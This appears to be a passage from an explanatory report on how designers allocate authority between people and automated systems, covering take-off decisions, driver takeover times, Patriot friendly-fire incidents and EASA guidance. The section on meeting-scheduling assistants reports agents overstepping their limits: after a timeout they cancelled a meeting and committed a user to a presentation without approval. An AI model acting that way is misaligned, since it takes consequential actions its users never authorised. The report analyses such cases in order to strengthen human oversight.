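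### The last moments before take-off speed

When an engine fails during the take-off run, pilots have very little time to decide whether to stop. Before each flight, the crew calculates V1, the speed from which they should continue the take-off. From that speed on, the aircraft can climb on its remaining engines but may no longer be able to stop on the runway.

Inagaki analysed this decision with a probability model published in 2000. A sensor in the model can give a false alert, and the pilot can misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike may feel like an engine failure. The pilot may also hesitate, unable to tell whether the alert is true. Wrong and late decisions both have costs, which depend on the situation. Inagaki proved that, under these assumptions, the decision should be neither fully automatic nor always the pilot's:

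- Far below V1, the pilot should have authority.
- Almost at V1, the computer should have authority if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed.
- Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

Authority passes to the computer because hesitation becomes more dangerous as the aircraft accelerates. An extra second of thought matters little at low speed, but close to V1 it may leave the pilot too little runway to stop.

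Inagaki also found a flaw in the usual cockpit warning. The message "engine failure" means abort the takeoff if it appears before V1 and continue if it appears after, so the pilot has to interpret it under extreme time pressure. A display reading "go" or "abort" would remove this step, and Inagaki showed that pilots would need such a display to keep authority throughout. In experiments with Takae and Moray, however, decisions were less accurate with a better display alone than when authority could pass between person and computer.

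Designers might want to limit a pilot's power to stop a take-off because stopping at high speed can end in an accident. Flight Safety Foundation cites US Federal Aviation Administration estimates that pilots reject one take-off in every 3,000 and that there is one runway overrun accident or incident in every 4.5 million take-offs. According to BCA (2019), a Dutch aerospace laboratory found that the rate of accidents and serious incidents in high-speed rejections had fallen by 24% since the industry introduced a training programme in 1993, but was still too high.

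Experienced pilots also make needless stops. Masson's *Any rejected takeoff from above V1 is a potential overrun* quotes an account of a take-off at London Gatwick on 28 June 2024. When an automated voice called "V1", the first officer pulled back the thrust levers instead of moving his hand to the control column. He briefly pushed them forward again, then rejected the take-off. The aircraft stopped with about 700 metres of runway left, and its brakes caught fire. The first officer knew the aircraft type well and could not explain what he had done.

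A computer that never let pilots stop after V1 would have prevented this incident, but it could cause a worse one. SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff* makes an exception for an aircraft that will not fly, for example because its load is in the wrong place. The crew may discover this only when they try to lift the nose, after V1, and then have to stop even if they run off the end of the runway. OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren't new* cites a 2017 MD-83 accident to show that rejecting a take-off above V1 can be right. Inagaki's proof concerns the response to an engine-failure alert, so it does not justify a general lock on the controls.

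Aircraft makers are automating more of the take-off. In August 2026, AVweb's *Embraer Automatic Takeoff System Nears Certification* described a system for Embraer's E2 airliners that lifts the nose automatically and optimises the start of the climb, while the crew supervises and can intervene. Designers of such systems will have to decide whether a pilot should be able to intervene in the same way at every speed.

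### The case for keeping final authority with people

A designer who removes an override because the system is reliable has to know how reliable it is. If the threshold is one wrong decision in 300, as in the first example, the system would have to make about 900 decisions in a row without an error before the designer could be 95% confident that it meets the threshold. Even then, the result would hold only for conditions like those in the test. Inagaki argues that people still supervise automated systems mainly because designers cannot foresee everything that may happen during a system's lifetime.

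Uncertainty about p can be enough to justify an override. Suppose the designer's best estimate of p is 0.001, but there is a one in ten chance that the true value is 0.05, because conditions in service may differ from those in the tests. The expected loss depends on the average of p, which is 0.0059. The expected loss is 0.59 without an override and about 0.43 with one, so the designer should keep the override even though the system is probably reliable enough without it.

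Rare catastrophes have a similar effect. Suppose one wrong decision in 1,000 causes a loss of 1,000,000 units instead of 100. At p = 0.001, this would happen once in a million decisions, so ordinary testing would probably miss it. Yet it would raise the expected loss to 1.10 without an override and 0.64 with one, provided that people caught catastrophic errors as often as ordinary ones. The 2002 collision shows that a person can also cause the catastrophe, so designers have to look for rare disasters caused by people as well as by the automatic system.

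Some people also reject expected loss as the standard when lives are at stake, and would choose the arrangement with the least bad worst case. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) offers a compromise that measures running costs and expected harm separately. It discards any policy if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A regulator can then decide how much harm is tolerable and choose the cheapest remaining policy within that limit.

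The formula can also mislead when the person and the machine tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that two-thirds of the system's errors are easy to see and cause a loss of 25 units each, and the person catches 90% of them. The other third come from faulty data that the person also relies on. These cause a loss of 250 each, and the person catches none. The person still catches 60% of all errors and the average loss per error is still 100, as in the first example. But at p = 0.01 the expected loss with the override is now about 1.05, slightly more than without it.

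*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem with AI advice. People tend to treat the advice as independent evidence even when it rests on information they already have, so they count that information twice. In the paper's model, a person with an AI adviser may therefore decide worse than the person alone. If the overlap in information is large, having the AI advise the person is never the best option. The person should decide alone while the AI is weak, and the AI should decide alone once it is strong enough.

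Shared information therefore weakens the case for an override. The case can be stronger when many cars run the same software, because one flaw may cause thousands of them to make the same mistake on the same day. Their drivers are less likely to fail all at once, as long as they can see the danger for themselves.

People may also object to losing the final word, even if losing it would make them safer. International law gives some support to this objection. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances, and Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge that a strict reading would rule out automatic braking. The pilots' associations object to automatic decisions on similar grounds. Passengers and patients may reasonably want the machine to be under the control of someone who can stop it and who either shares their risks or has to answer to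 them.

This is a good reason to accept a somewhat higher expected loss in return for real human control, but a poor reason to keep an override that nobody has time to use, since that gives people responsibility without control. Like the arguments from uncertainty and rare catastrophes, this argument assumes that the person can catch at least some errors. If d is close to zero, an override can only add needless interventions.

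### A procedure for each type of decision

One system may need several arrangements. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), on software that operates a computer for its user, notes that money transfers, deletions, password handling, changes of permission and outgoing messages do not all need the same oversight. Each does need an explicit rule. A designer can work through the following steps for each type of decision:

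1. Write down what happens if the action is wrong, what happens if a right action comes too late, and whether anyone can undo the damage. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats reversibility as the most important criterion because it turns an error into a mere cost.
2. Compare the time available with the time a competent person needs to review the decision. If there is too little time for a review, approval first is impossible, and the designer has to let the system act without it or not automate the action.
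3. Check whether the person, or some independent test, can detect an error without relying on the system's own data. Check too whether an attacker could manipulate that data.
4. Estimate the lowest and highest plausible values of p, d, f, W and O, and calculate the expected loss of each arrangement across those ranges. Include the cost of the person's time.
5. If the best arrangement changes within those ranges, start with one that keeps errors reversible, and collect better data.
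6. Repeat the calculation when there is evidence from service. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements for AI agents only as they demonstrate reliability. The same evidence may also show that the requirements should be stricter.

The steps will often lead to one of these results:

| Stakes and reversibility | Time available | Usual choice |
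|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, easy to undo | Any | Automatic unless overridden |
| High stakes, hard to undo | Enough to review the action first | Approval first |
| High stakes | Enough to stop the action, but not to approve it first | Automatic unless overridden, if tests show that people catch errors in time |
| High stakes | Too little to do either | Automatic without relying on an override, if acting is clearly safer than not acting; otherwise no automation |

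A software agent can delete a customer database if there is a tested backup, and then tell the user how to restore it. If there is no backup, the agent should wait for approval, since a few minutes' delay does little harm. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, asking the user after an irreversible action notifies them but gives them no control.

The 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, leads to a different choice. When the ground warning sounded, the pilot pulled up and applied maximum thrust, but the speed brakes were still extended from the descent, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that the aircraft should have retracted them automatically, because it is almost impossible to imagine a pilot wanting speed brakes and maximum thrust at once. The stakes were extreme and there was no time to ask, but retracting the brakes would have supported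 the pilot's attempt to climb. Inagaki adds that pilots could approve such life-saving actions before an emergency.

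## How to check that a person has time to intervene

An override can prevent harm only if the person finishes using it before the intervention window closes. To check this, a designer can draw up a *time budget*, which lists each step from the first sign of a wrong decision to its correction and how long that step takes. The designer can then compare the total time with the length of the window.

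### The time budget

Five steps use up time:

1. The person notices that something has changed.
2. The person understands what the system is doing and whether it is wrong.
3. The person decides whether to intervene, and how.
4. The person acts, which may mean putting down a phone and reaching for a control.
5. The machine responds. Brakes have to bite, engines have to speed up, and a software agent has to stop what it is running.

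Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, list similar steps for a driver: perceiving a signal, processing it, selecting a response, moving hands and feet back to the controls, and braking or steering. They measure time only up to the driver's first input, but a designer also has to count the time the intervention takes to work. If a driver needs five seconds to start braking and the car needs three more to slow down enough, the window for intervening has to last at least eight seconds.

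The window for intervening opens when the person could first notice the wrong decision, which may be long after the system made it. Suppose a drone selects a route past a crane and starts to turn 20 seconds later, but shows nothing on the operator's screen in the meantime. The operator cannot use those 20 seconds. The window closes at a different moment for each control, so the available time needs to be calculated separately for each one.

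At Munich, the aircraft lost two-fifths of the height it had when it began to bank during the first step alone. The captain completed the fourth step just as the go-around button stopped working.

### Why slow responses matter more than the average

People differ in how long they take, and the same person differs from one day to the next. Suppose that the first four steps together take a median of 5 seconds, and that the times follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. Most people then respond fairly quickly and a few take very long. If the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.6, the share of people who respond within t seconds is Φ(ln(t/5)/0.6), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

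| Time left for the person | Share who respond in time |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 50% |
| 6 seconds | 62% |
| 8 seconds | 78% |
| 12 seconds | 93% |
| 20 seconds | 99% |

People in this example take 6 seconds to respond on average. If a designer allows only that long, 38% of people will respond too late, and 7% will still be too late if the designer allows 12 seconds.

A second group could have the same average but half the spread, with a log standard deviation of 0.3. Only about 0.7% of that group would take longer than 12 seconds, a tenth as many as in the first group. Reporting only the average would hide this difference.

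Small delays in the machine also matter. If the whole window lasts 8 seconds and the machine takes one second to respond, the person has 7 seconds, and the share in time falls from 78% to 71%. Some people may never notice the problem. If one person in ten does not, people given the full 8 seconds catch at most 70% of errors. This figure is an upper limit on d, the chance of catching a wrong decision in the expected-loss formula, because someone who responds in time may still choose the wrong response.

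### How long drivers take to resume control

Driving experiments provide the most measurements of how long people take to intervene. In most of them, a simulated car drives itself until it meets something it cannot handle, such as a crashed vehicle in its lane. The car may then sound a takeover request, and the researchers time how long the driver takes to brake, steer or press a button.

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. They collected 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

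They estimated what slows drivers down by comparing conditions within the same study. Holding a device such as a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds on average. Looking at something without holding it added only 0.29 seconds, so much of the delay seems to come from freeing the hands. Drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over. A test that repeats the same emergency will therefore make drivers look faster than they would be on the road, where they may face it only once.

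Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available. They used the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a driver who took a long time to take over may have been able to act sooner. Average takeover times from relaxed tests and from emergencies are therefore not directly comparable.

Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to set a safe time budget. The slowest drivers determine the risk of a crash, some experiments left out drivers who never responded, and nearly all the studies took place in simulators. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) still treats an average of about 2.72 seconds as the minimum a driver needs to regain control safely, though many drivers would need longer. The paper's tests of two real cars are more useful. When the cars were about to leave their lane, they requested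 a takeover only 0.47 to 0.56 seconds beforehand, so almost no driver who relied on the request could have responded in time.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time a car should allow for a driver to take over. Recommendations in the studies they compare range from 5 to 15 seconds. Many experiments gave drivers 7 seconds, although one of the first found that drivers given that long had a poor grasp of the traffic around them.

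Liang and colleagues propose adding a buffer to each driver's predicted takeover time. In the eleven studies they compared, the typical takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds, and the recommended time budget was on average 6.00 seconds longer. More than two-thirds of the recommended time therefore came after the driver's first input. But eight of the studies recommended a budget at least as long as the longest they had tested, so the 6-second buffer may partly reflect which budgets the researchers chose to try.

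Liang and colleagues conclude that more time helps only up to a point, after which outcomes get worse. A driver who gets a request to take over long before any danger is visible may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it.

A person can respond quickly but still make mistakes. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, had 24 people nap in a simulator for up to an hour after a short night's sleep. The car then woke them and gave them 30 seconds to take over. Drivers who woke from light sleep took clearly longer to respond than drivers who had been awake. Those who woke from deeper sleep were not reliably slower than the awake drivers, but they made more driving errors. Recording only response times would have missed these errors, which were more dangerous than the slower responses.

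### What happens after the driver takes over

Recordings from real roads show why the budget should include the fifth step. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers whose cars could steer and control their own speed. It excludes planned turns, lane changes and similar manoeuvres, and examines 6,206 of the rest.

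They measured danger by the time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The median conflict took about two seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter lasted more than five.

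A driver who takes over with one second to spare may be too late. Wang and Zhou suggest that cars should keep assessing whether to add their own braking while the driver's response builds up.

The recordings also show the limits of warnings. In about 30% of the 323 takeovers in which the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead, that vehicle was plainly visible in the video, but the car's data omitted it, registered it late or described it inconsistently. A car cannot warn of something it has not detected, so in such cases the driver has to notice the danger unaided. Because the study covers only drivers who took over, it cannot show how many others should have but did not.

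### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. An operator has to authorise each shot in its semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the manufacturer's description of "automated operations" with a "man-in-the-loop (human) override". During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft.

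The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado did not answer an electronic request to identify itself, probably because its identification equipment had lost power. The Patriot crew launched a missile in self-defence.

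The crew had about one minute to decide, more than 20 times the average takeover time in the driving studies. That was plenty of time to press a button or leave it alone, but they lacked the means to understand what they were seeing. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no direct data link to headquarters and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They also had not loaded the codes for a second type of identification signal. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the aircraft's changing path would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

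After this, commanders tried to make time for a second look before each shot. Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for over 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* that units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The system could then track a target but not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Then radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. The officer did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor detected no missile at the expected place, but it detected a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

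Standby was a safe state, and the crews could have stayed in it while they checked the track. The officer took them out of it with an order that sounded like preparation but in effect gave permission to fire. Operators could still have aborted the missile in flight, and an army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not done so. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them.

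The US Air Force then required its own approval for every Patriot shot. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to work. The new rule reduced the risk to friendly aircraft but left Patriot of little use against the missiles it was meant to stop.

### A system that waits for the pilot to act first

The ground collision avoidance system on fighter aircraft warns the pilot first and takes control only if the pilot does not respond. By the time it acts, an alert pilot should already have pulled up, so the lack of a response is evidence that the pilot is unconscious, distracted or disoriented.

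The designer has to work backwards from the moment of impact. If the aircraft needs three seconds to recover from a dive, the computer has to start the recovery at least three seconds before impact, plus a margin for error. The pilot has until then to act. Starting the recovery later gives the pilot more time and makes needless recoveries rarer, but reduces the margin.

In automatic mode, a Patriot missile system will fire if an inattentive crew fails to stop it. A fighter jet's recovery system can also act without the pilot's input, because pulling up is almost always right when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. There is no similarly reliable default for an unidentified aircraft on a radar screen.

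### How to lengthen the window

If too few people can respond in time, the designer can try to speed them up or give them more time. Better warnings help, particularly if they include a sound or vibration. But the slowest responses come from people who are asleep, confused or busy, and it is often easier to change what the machine does than to make these people respond faster.

The machine can announce an action before starting it. In the lognormal example, announcing it four seconds ahead would lengthen an 8-second allowance to 12 seconds and raise the share of interventions made in time from 78% to 93%. This works only if the announcement reveals the error. A pilot who expected a right turn can tell that something is wrong from "turning left" but not from "adjusting course."

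The machine can also act in reversible steps. A software agent that has to delete old customer records could first move them to an unused folder and erase them a week later, which gives a person a week to intervene instead of a fraction of a second. However, small steps can add up if the machine repeats them after each correction, as the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic nose-down commands did.

Finally, the machine can move to a safe state and stay there until a person decides. In the experiment by Tomzig and colleagues, the car stopped if the driver had not taken over after 30 seconds. Stopping is reasonable on an empty country road but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-flight. A designer therefore has to find a safe state for each situation and check how long the machine can hold it. An aircraft, for example, can circle at a safe height only as long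 as its fuel lasts.

### When to explain a decision

An explanation can speed up the second step, understanding, but reading it takes time. In the lognormal example, if people have 8 seconds and spend 3 of them reading an explanation that does not speed up their judgement, only half will respond in time.

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* asks developers to define when an explanation will be available. Under its objective EXP-15, they have to consider how urgent the situation is, what the user needs and how the timing affects the operation. A companion objective, EXP-16, requires that users can ask for more detail. The guidance distinguishes several moments:

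- *Before the operation*, training teaches users how the system works, so that they can interpret its behaviour later without an explanation.
- *Before a decision or action*, the system should inform the user if the outcome will affect the operation. If it can lower the landing gear, it should tell the crew first, because the extended gear changes how the aircraft performs. Advance notice also avoids startling them.
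- *During a decision or action*, the system should give strategic information about long-term effects. The more an action concerns the next few moments, the earlier the explanation should come.
- *After a decision or action*, the system can explain itself if the user asks, or to update the user's picture of the situation. In an emergency, EASA sees no benefit in explaining in real time.

These recommendations conflict when an action is both immediate and urgent. The user should hear about it beforehand but has no time for an explanation. A short announcement may solve this, since "gear down" takes a second to say and the reasons can follow. The crew can then object to the action but cannot check the reasoning behind it. If the reasoning might be wrong, the designer should not count on the crew to catch the error.

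The guidance gives no figures for any of these moments. A developer can work them out from the time budget by measuring how long users take to respond with and without the explanation.

### Ask, wait, then act or buy time

Sometimes a system can identify a person who would decide better but cannot predict when, or whether, that person will answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, encountered this problem with software assistants that managed meetings for their research group at the University of Southern California.

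The first version of the assistant learned from examples when to ask its user, but then waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant acted alone. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, in five-minute steps.

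The researchers replaced the fixed rule with *transfer-of-control strategies*, planned sequences of steps. In their notation, H(5)A means the human has five minutes to decide, and if they don't, the agent decides alone. A strategy can also include a step, written D, that gains time but has a downside, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. Under the strategy HDA, the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, and makes the decision itself if there is still no answer.

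To choose a strategy, the agent calculates its expected value. If the quality of each side's decision stays constant, the value of asking a person and then acting at time T is:

∫₀ᵀ r(t)[H − W(t)] dt + [1 − R(T)][A − W(T)]

Here H is the value of the person's decision, and A is the value of the agent's. W(t) is the loss from waiting until time t, r(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, and R(T) is the probability of an answer by the deadline T. The first part covers the cases in which the person answers in time, and the second covers the rest.

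Differentiating this with respect to T shows that the agent should keep waiting as long as the chance of an answer in the next minute, multiplied by H − A, exceeds the loss from waiting that minute. Suppose a user who hasn't answered has a 10% chance of replying in any given minute, and the user's decision is worth 50 units more than the agent's. Waiting another minute is then worthwhile if it loses less than 5 units. An hour before the meeting, waiting loses almost nothing, so the agent should wait. Once six people are sitting in the room, waiting may lose more than 5 units a minute, in which case the agent should act or postpone.

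The group used the assistants for more than six months, and the researchers report that the new version made sensible choices throughout. But the stakes were low, and the users were researchers who understood the system. The users still wanted firm limits, so the researchers let them forbid particular actions or require the assistants to ask them first.

The early failures also show that an agent with a deadline treats a person's silence as permission once the deadline passes. This is acceptable if the agent's default action is easy to undo, like a short postponement, but it is a nuisance if the default cancels a meeting and could be a disaster if it erases a database. A designer should therefore choose the default before setting the deadline.

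### What each kind of authority demands of attention

The time budget assumes that the person is there to notice. How much attention that takes depends on the authority the person holds:

| Authority | What the person has to follow | When the window usually opens |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Every decision | When the system shows its decision |
| Partial | The situation and every action | When an action begins to look wrong |
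| Limited | Alerts | When an alert sounds |

Full authority gives the earliest warning but requires the most work. If a system makes a decision every 30 seconds and each check takes 10 seconds, checking takes up a third of the person's time. Three such systems would take up all of it, and decisions would pile up whenever one check ran long. A person who falls behind in practice only sees the actions, even though they formally have full authority.

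A person with partial authority does not have to check every decision, but must accurately track the situation to recognise a wrong action. This is hard when little seems to happen. The National Academies note that people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and outside the centre of their vision. Automation also frees people to do other tasks, which is often why an organisation bought it, and those tasks compete with supervision for their attention.

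An American general described the Patriot crews' task as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay vigilant under such conditions, and says that officials sometimes counted little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as human control. A time budget for partial authority should therefore use response times from people who have been supervising for hours while also doing their usual other work.

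Under limited authority, at EASA's level 3A, nobody has to watch all the time. This suits an operator with several drones, but the operator knows almost nothing about a drone when it raises an alert, so the second step takes longer. The system also has to recognise that something is wrong and raise the alert early enough. If it does not recognise the problem, as with the vehicles missing from Wang and Zhou's data, the operator may never get a chance to intervene.

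## How to design for cooperation or for collaboration

How closely a user has to follow a system also depends on how the two divide the work. In a design for *cooperation* (EASA's level 2A), the system helps the user reach the user's own goal by doing tasks that its developers fixed in advance. In a design for *collaboration* (level 2B), the user and the system share a goal and can redivide the tasks as they work.

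| Design choice | Cooperation | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Whose goal the system serves | The user's | A shared goal, set in advance |
| Who does which task | Fixed in advance | Can change during the operation |
| Picture of the situation | Need not be shared | Shared |
| Communication | Feedback on decisions and actions | Constant, in both directions |
| Purpose of explanations | Let the user follow and check the system | Also let the two negotiate |
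| Who may propose a change of plan | Normally the user | Either |

Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system is a design for cooperation. It listens to the ground controller's radio instructions, plans a route to the gate or runway and shows it to the crew. Once the crew confirm the route and activate the system, it steers, brakes and avoids obstacles. The crew can take over at any time, but otherwise the division of tasks stays fixed.

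EASA invented its example of collaboration because in 2024 it knew of no compelling level 2 system outside research. Its imaginary co-pilot, Proxima, supports the only pilot of a large airliner. In the scenario, the automatic flight controls fail during a descent towards Frankfurt and the pilot has to fly by hand. Proxima can then handle the radio, the navigation entries, the landing gear and the failure.

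When a pilot and an AI system share a goal, the system's developers or the airline chose that goal, perhaps to arrive on time with the least fuel, and the system itself doesn't want anything. A pilot who disagrees with the system may therefore be disagreeing with priorities that someone at the airline set months earlier. EASA suggests that explanations include the goal behind a decision and any trade-off between cost, risk and operational needs, which would let the pilot see when this is the case.

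Collaboration also needs far more communication, which takes time and can go wrong. EASA notes that ordinary speech is flexible and needs no special training, but makes misunderstandings more likely. A system that uses it has to acknowledge the user's intent and warn users who may have misunderstood a message.

### Allocation schemes and patterns

The *allocation scheme* covers every task the system may ever perform. The *allocation pattern* is the set of tasks it has at a given moment.

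EASA's example is a system that manages an aircraft's altitude. Its scheme might include moving the horizontal control surfaces, extending the flaps, setting thrust, and choosing a reference altitude and engaging the autopilot. The system has no access to anything outside its scheme. In cruise, its pattern might include only monitoring and managing speed to hold altitude. In the initial climb, the pattern might include flaps, ailerons, thrust, attitude and speed.

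The example also shows why designers should check each pattern against the scheme. The climb pattern includes ailerons, even though they mainly roll the aircraft and EASA doesn't name them among the altitude tasks.

The scheme is fixed at both levels, but the pattern is predefined at 2A and dynamic at 2B. A predefined pattern can presumably still change between climb and cruise, as long as the designers decided beforehand when to change it. In a collaborative design, the pilot or the system can also change it for a reason the designers had not anticipated, such as a sick passenger.

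This flexibility makes testing much harder. If each of six tasks can belong to either the pilot or the system, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to divide the tasks and 64 × 63 = 4,032 possible changes from one division to another. A cooperative design that goes through four divisions in a fixed order has only three changes to test. The designer of a collaborative system can reduce the number by grouping related tasks so that they always change hands together. Three groups of two tasks give 8 divisions and 56 changes.

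Standard safety analysis is of limited help with these changes. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, explain that techniques such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to failed components, deal poorly with human performance and changing situations. The designer therefore needs a good list of tasks before deciding who may do them. CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, describes a framework from the SafeTeam project in which designers first interview users and break the work into tasks and subtasks, then apply a set of teaming principles and assess the result.

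### One air traffic conflict in both designs

EASA gives conflict resolution in air traffic control as an example of cooperation, but a designer could also design it for collaboration. Suppose that two airliners at 35,000 feet are on crossing routes and in eight minutes will be less than the required five nautical miles apart. If one descends 1,000 feet, they will be safely separated. The crew needs about a minute to answer and begin the descent, which takes another minute, so the controller has at most six minutes to decide.

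In a cooperative design, the exchange might go like this:

1. The system shows the conflict and its solution, a left turn for the eastbound flight. A countdown shows that it will send the instruction in 60 seconds unless the controller cancels.
2. The controller knows of a storm to the left and cancels.
3. The system confirms that it has sent nothing, returns the conflict to the controller and shows how much time is left.
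4. The controller tells the northbound flight to descend. The system checks the new path and shows no further conflict.

In a collaborative design, the same conflict might lead to a longer exchange:

1. The system proposes the left turn and gives its reason, which is that both flights can keep their altitude with the shortest detour.
2. The controller rejects the turn because of the storm. The system adds the storm to its picture and shows that its own weather data are ten minutes old.
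3. The system proposes that the northbound flight descend. The controller has heard reports of turbulence below and proposes a right turn for the eastbound flight.
4. The system warns that this turn would bring the flight too close to a third aircraft. The controller knows that the third aircraft is about to descend, because a colleague has just agreed to it by phone, and tells the system so.
5. The controller keeps the right turn. The system sends it, and will raise an alert if the third aircraft hasn't started to descend within two minutes.

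In the cooperative design, the controller can cancel with one press, but the system is never told about the storm and may propose the same left turn for the next flight. In the collaborative design, the warning makes the controller state an assumption, which the system can then check. The risk is that a less confident controller would have given in at step 4 despite being right.

The longer exchange also takes up more of the intervention window. If each step takes 20 seconds, the five steps take 100 seconds. There is enough time for that here, but not if the system detects the conflict only 90 seconds before the last useful moment to intervene. When time is short, a collaborative system should therefore offer one proposal and accept a yes or no. EASA expects systems that use speech to be able to switch from ordinary language to set phrases, depending on the situation and how well the dialogue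 is going.

### What EASA asks designers to build

EASA's 2024 guidance contains nine objectives, HF-01 to HF-09, for how people and AI systems work together. EASA wrote them for collaborative systems, although its notes on HF-04 also set a requirement for cooperative ones.

| Objective | What the designer has to build |
|---|---|
| HF-01 | A model of the system, its surroundings and the user's state that can predict the near future |
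| HF-02 | Displays or speech that improve the user's own picture of the situation |
| HF-03 | A way for user and system to share their pictures |
| HF-04 | A request for a cross-check when procedures require one |
| HF-05 | In complex but normal situations, detection of a weak strategy, a better proposal with reasons, and a response if the user rejects it |
| HF-06 | In abnormal situations, a diagnosis, a remedy and a forecast of its consequences, and a response to the user's arguments |
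| HF-07 | When time is short, detection of poor decisions by the user, with an alert and help |
| HF-08 | Alternative solutions, and reasons for them |
| HF-09 | A way to change the allocation pattern during the operation |

The objectives may change. EASA didn't mention them when it announced Proposed Issue 03, and mefby's post on the draft doesn't cover them, so developers should compare each objective's wording in the draft and the 2024 version before relying on the latter.

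Under HF-01, the system needs suitable data for every pattern it may have, over a long enough period to build an accurate picture. For example, a system that may take over the radio halfway through a flight should listen from the start. HF-02 requires the system to select from those data only what users need, which depends on the phase of the operation, their current task and what they ask for.

HF-03 is harder to meet safely. EASA wants the shared picture to reflect the user's, and the system to change its picture when the user asks. The controller in the example could add a missing storm this way, but a controller who was wrong about the storm could pass on the error just as easily. A designer can reduce this risk by storing the correction and its source alongside the original data, and by having the system keep comparing the correction with that data.

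HF-06 also requires the system to diagnose its own faults by determining whether it has stopped working, is producing wrong output, or is relying on bad data. In EASA's example, a system that gives aircraft spoken instructions by radio should be able to detect that the transmitter has failed and that nobody has heard them. If the remedy is to take the system out of service, it should first tell the user what information will no longer be available.

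For HF-08, EASA describes two ways to reach agreement. The user and the system can work on a solution together, or they can work separately and then compare results. Working separately takes longer, but the user reaches a conclusion before seeing the system's result, which makes the comparison a better check.

### Cross-checks and vetoes

HF-04 adapts the "two man rule", under which a second person checks certain decisions before they take effect. This catches errors and keeps the second person informed about what the first is doing. When procedures require the user to check a decision by the system, the system must be able to request that check.

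EASA's notes don't specify what happens if the user doesn't answer. The objective refers to requesting "validation", which suggests that the user must approve an action before the system takes it. But the notes say that cooperative systems must give the user an opportunity to "double check or veto" any decision or action, and a system could also do this by counting down and then acting unless the user objects. The designer has to decide for each action whether the system will go ahead without an answer, and tell the user.

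A design for fleets of uncrewed naval boats shows how easily cooperation and collaboration can be confused. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) sorts the boats' actions into two modes before a mission. For routine manoeuvres, the boats act first and the operator can override them afterwards where that is physically possible. Safety-critical actions are "human-approved", and designers can lock them so that nobody can make them automatic during the mission. However, these actions also go ahead when a visible veto countdown runs out, so an operator who is busy elsewhere throughout the countdown is treated as having approved them. An action that needs real approval should be cancelled or stay on hold if the countdown ends without a response.

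The user also needs enough time to check the decision, which depends on how much there is to read and how critical the action is. EASA wants the system to communicate through a channel the user isn't already using, such as a visual message for a controller who is listening to the radio.

Automatic messages need to be designed with the same care as automatic movements. Boeing's auto-taxi system reads the controller's instructions back over the radio without waiting for the crew's approval. The crew can correct a wrong readback afterwards, but the controller may already have acted on it. The project description says this step gives the crew only partial authority, but still classifies the system as 2A because everything else about it fits cooperation. That is hard to reconcile with EASA's rule that the highest level determines the classification.

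### When the user rejects a proposal

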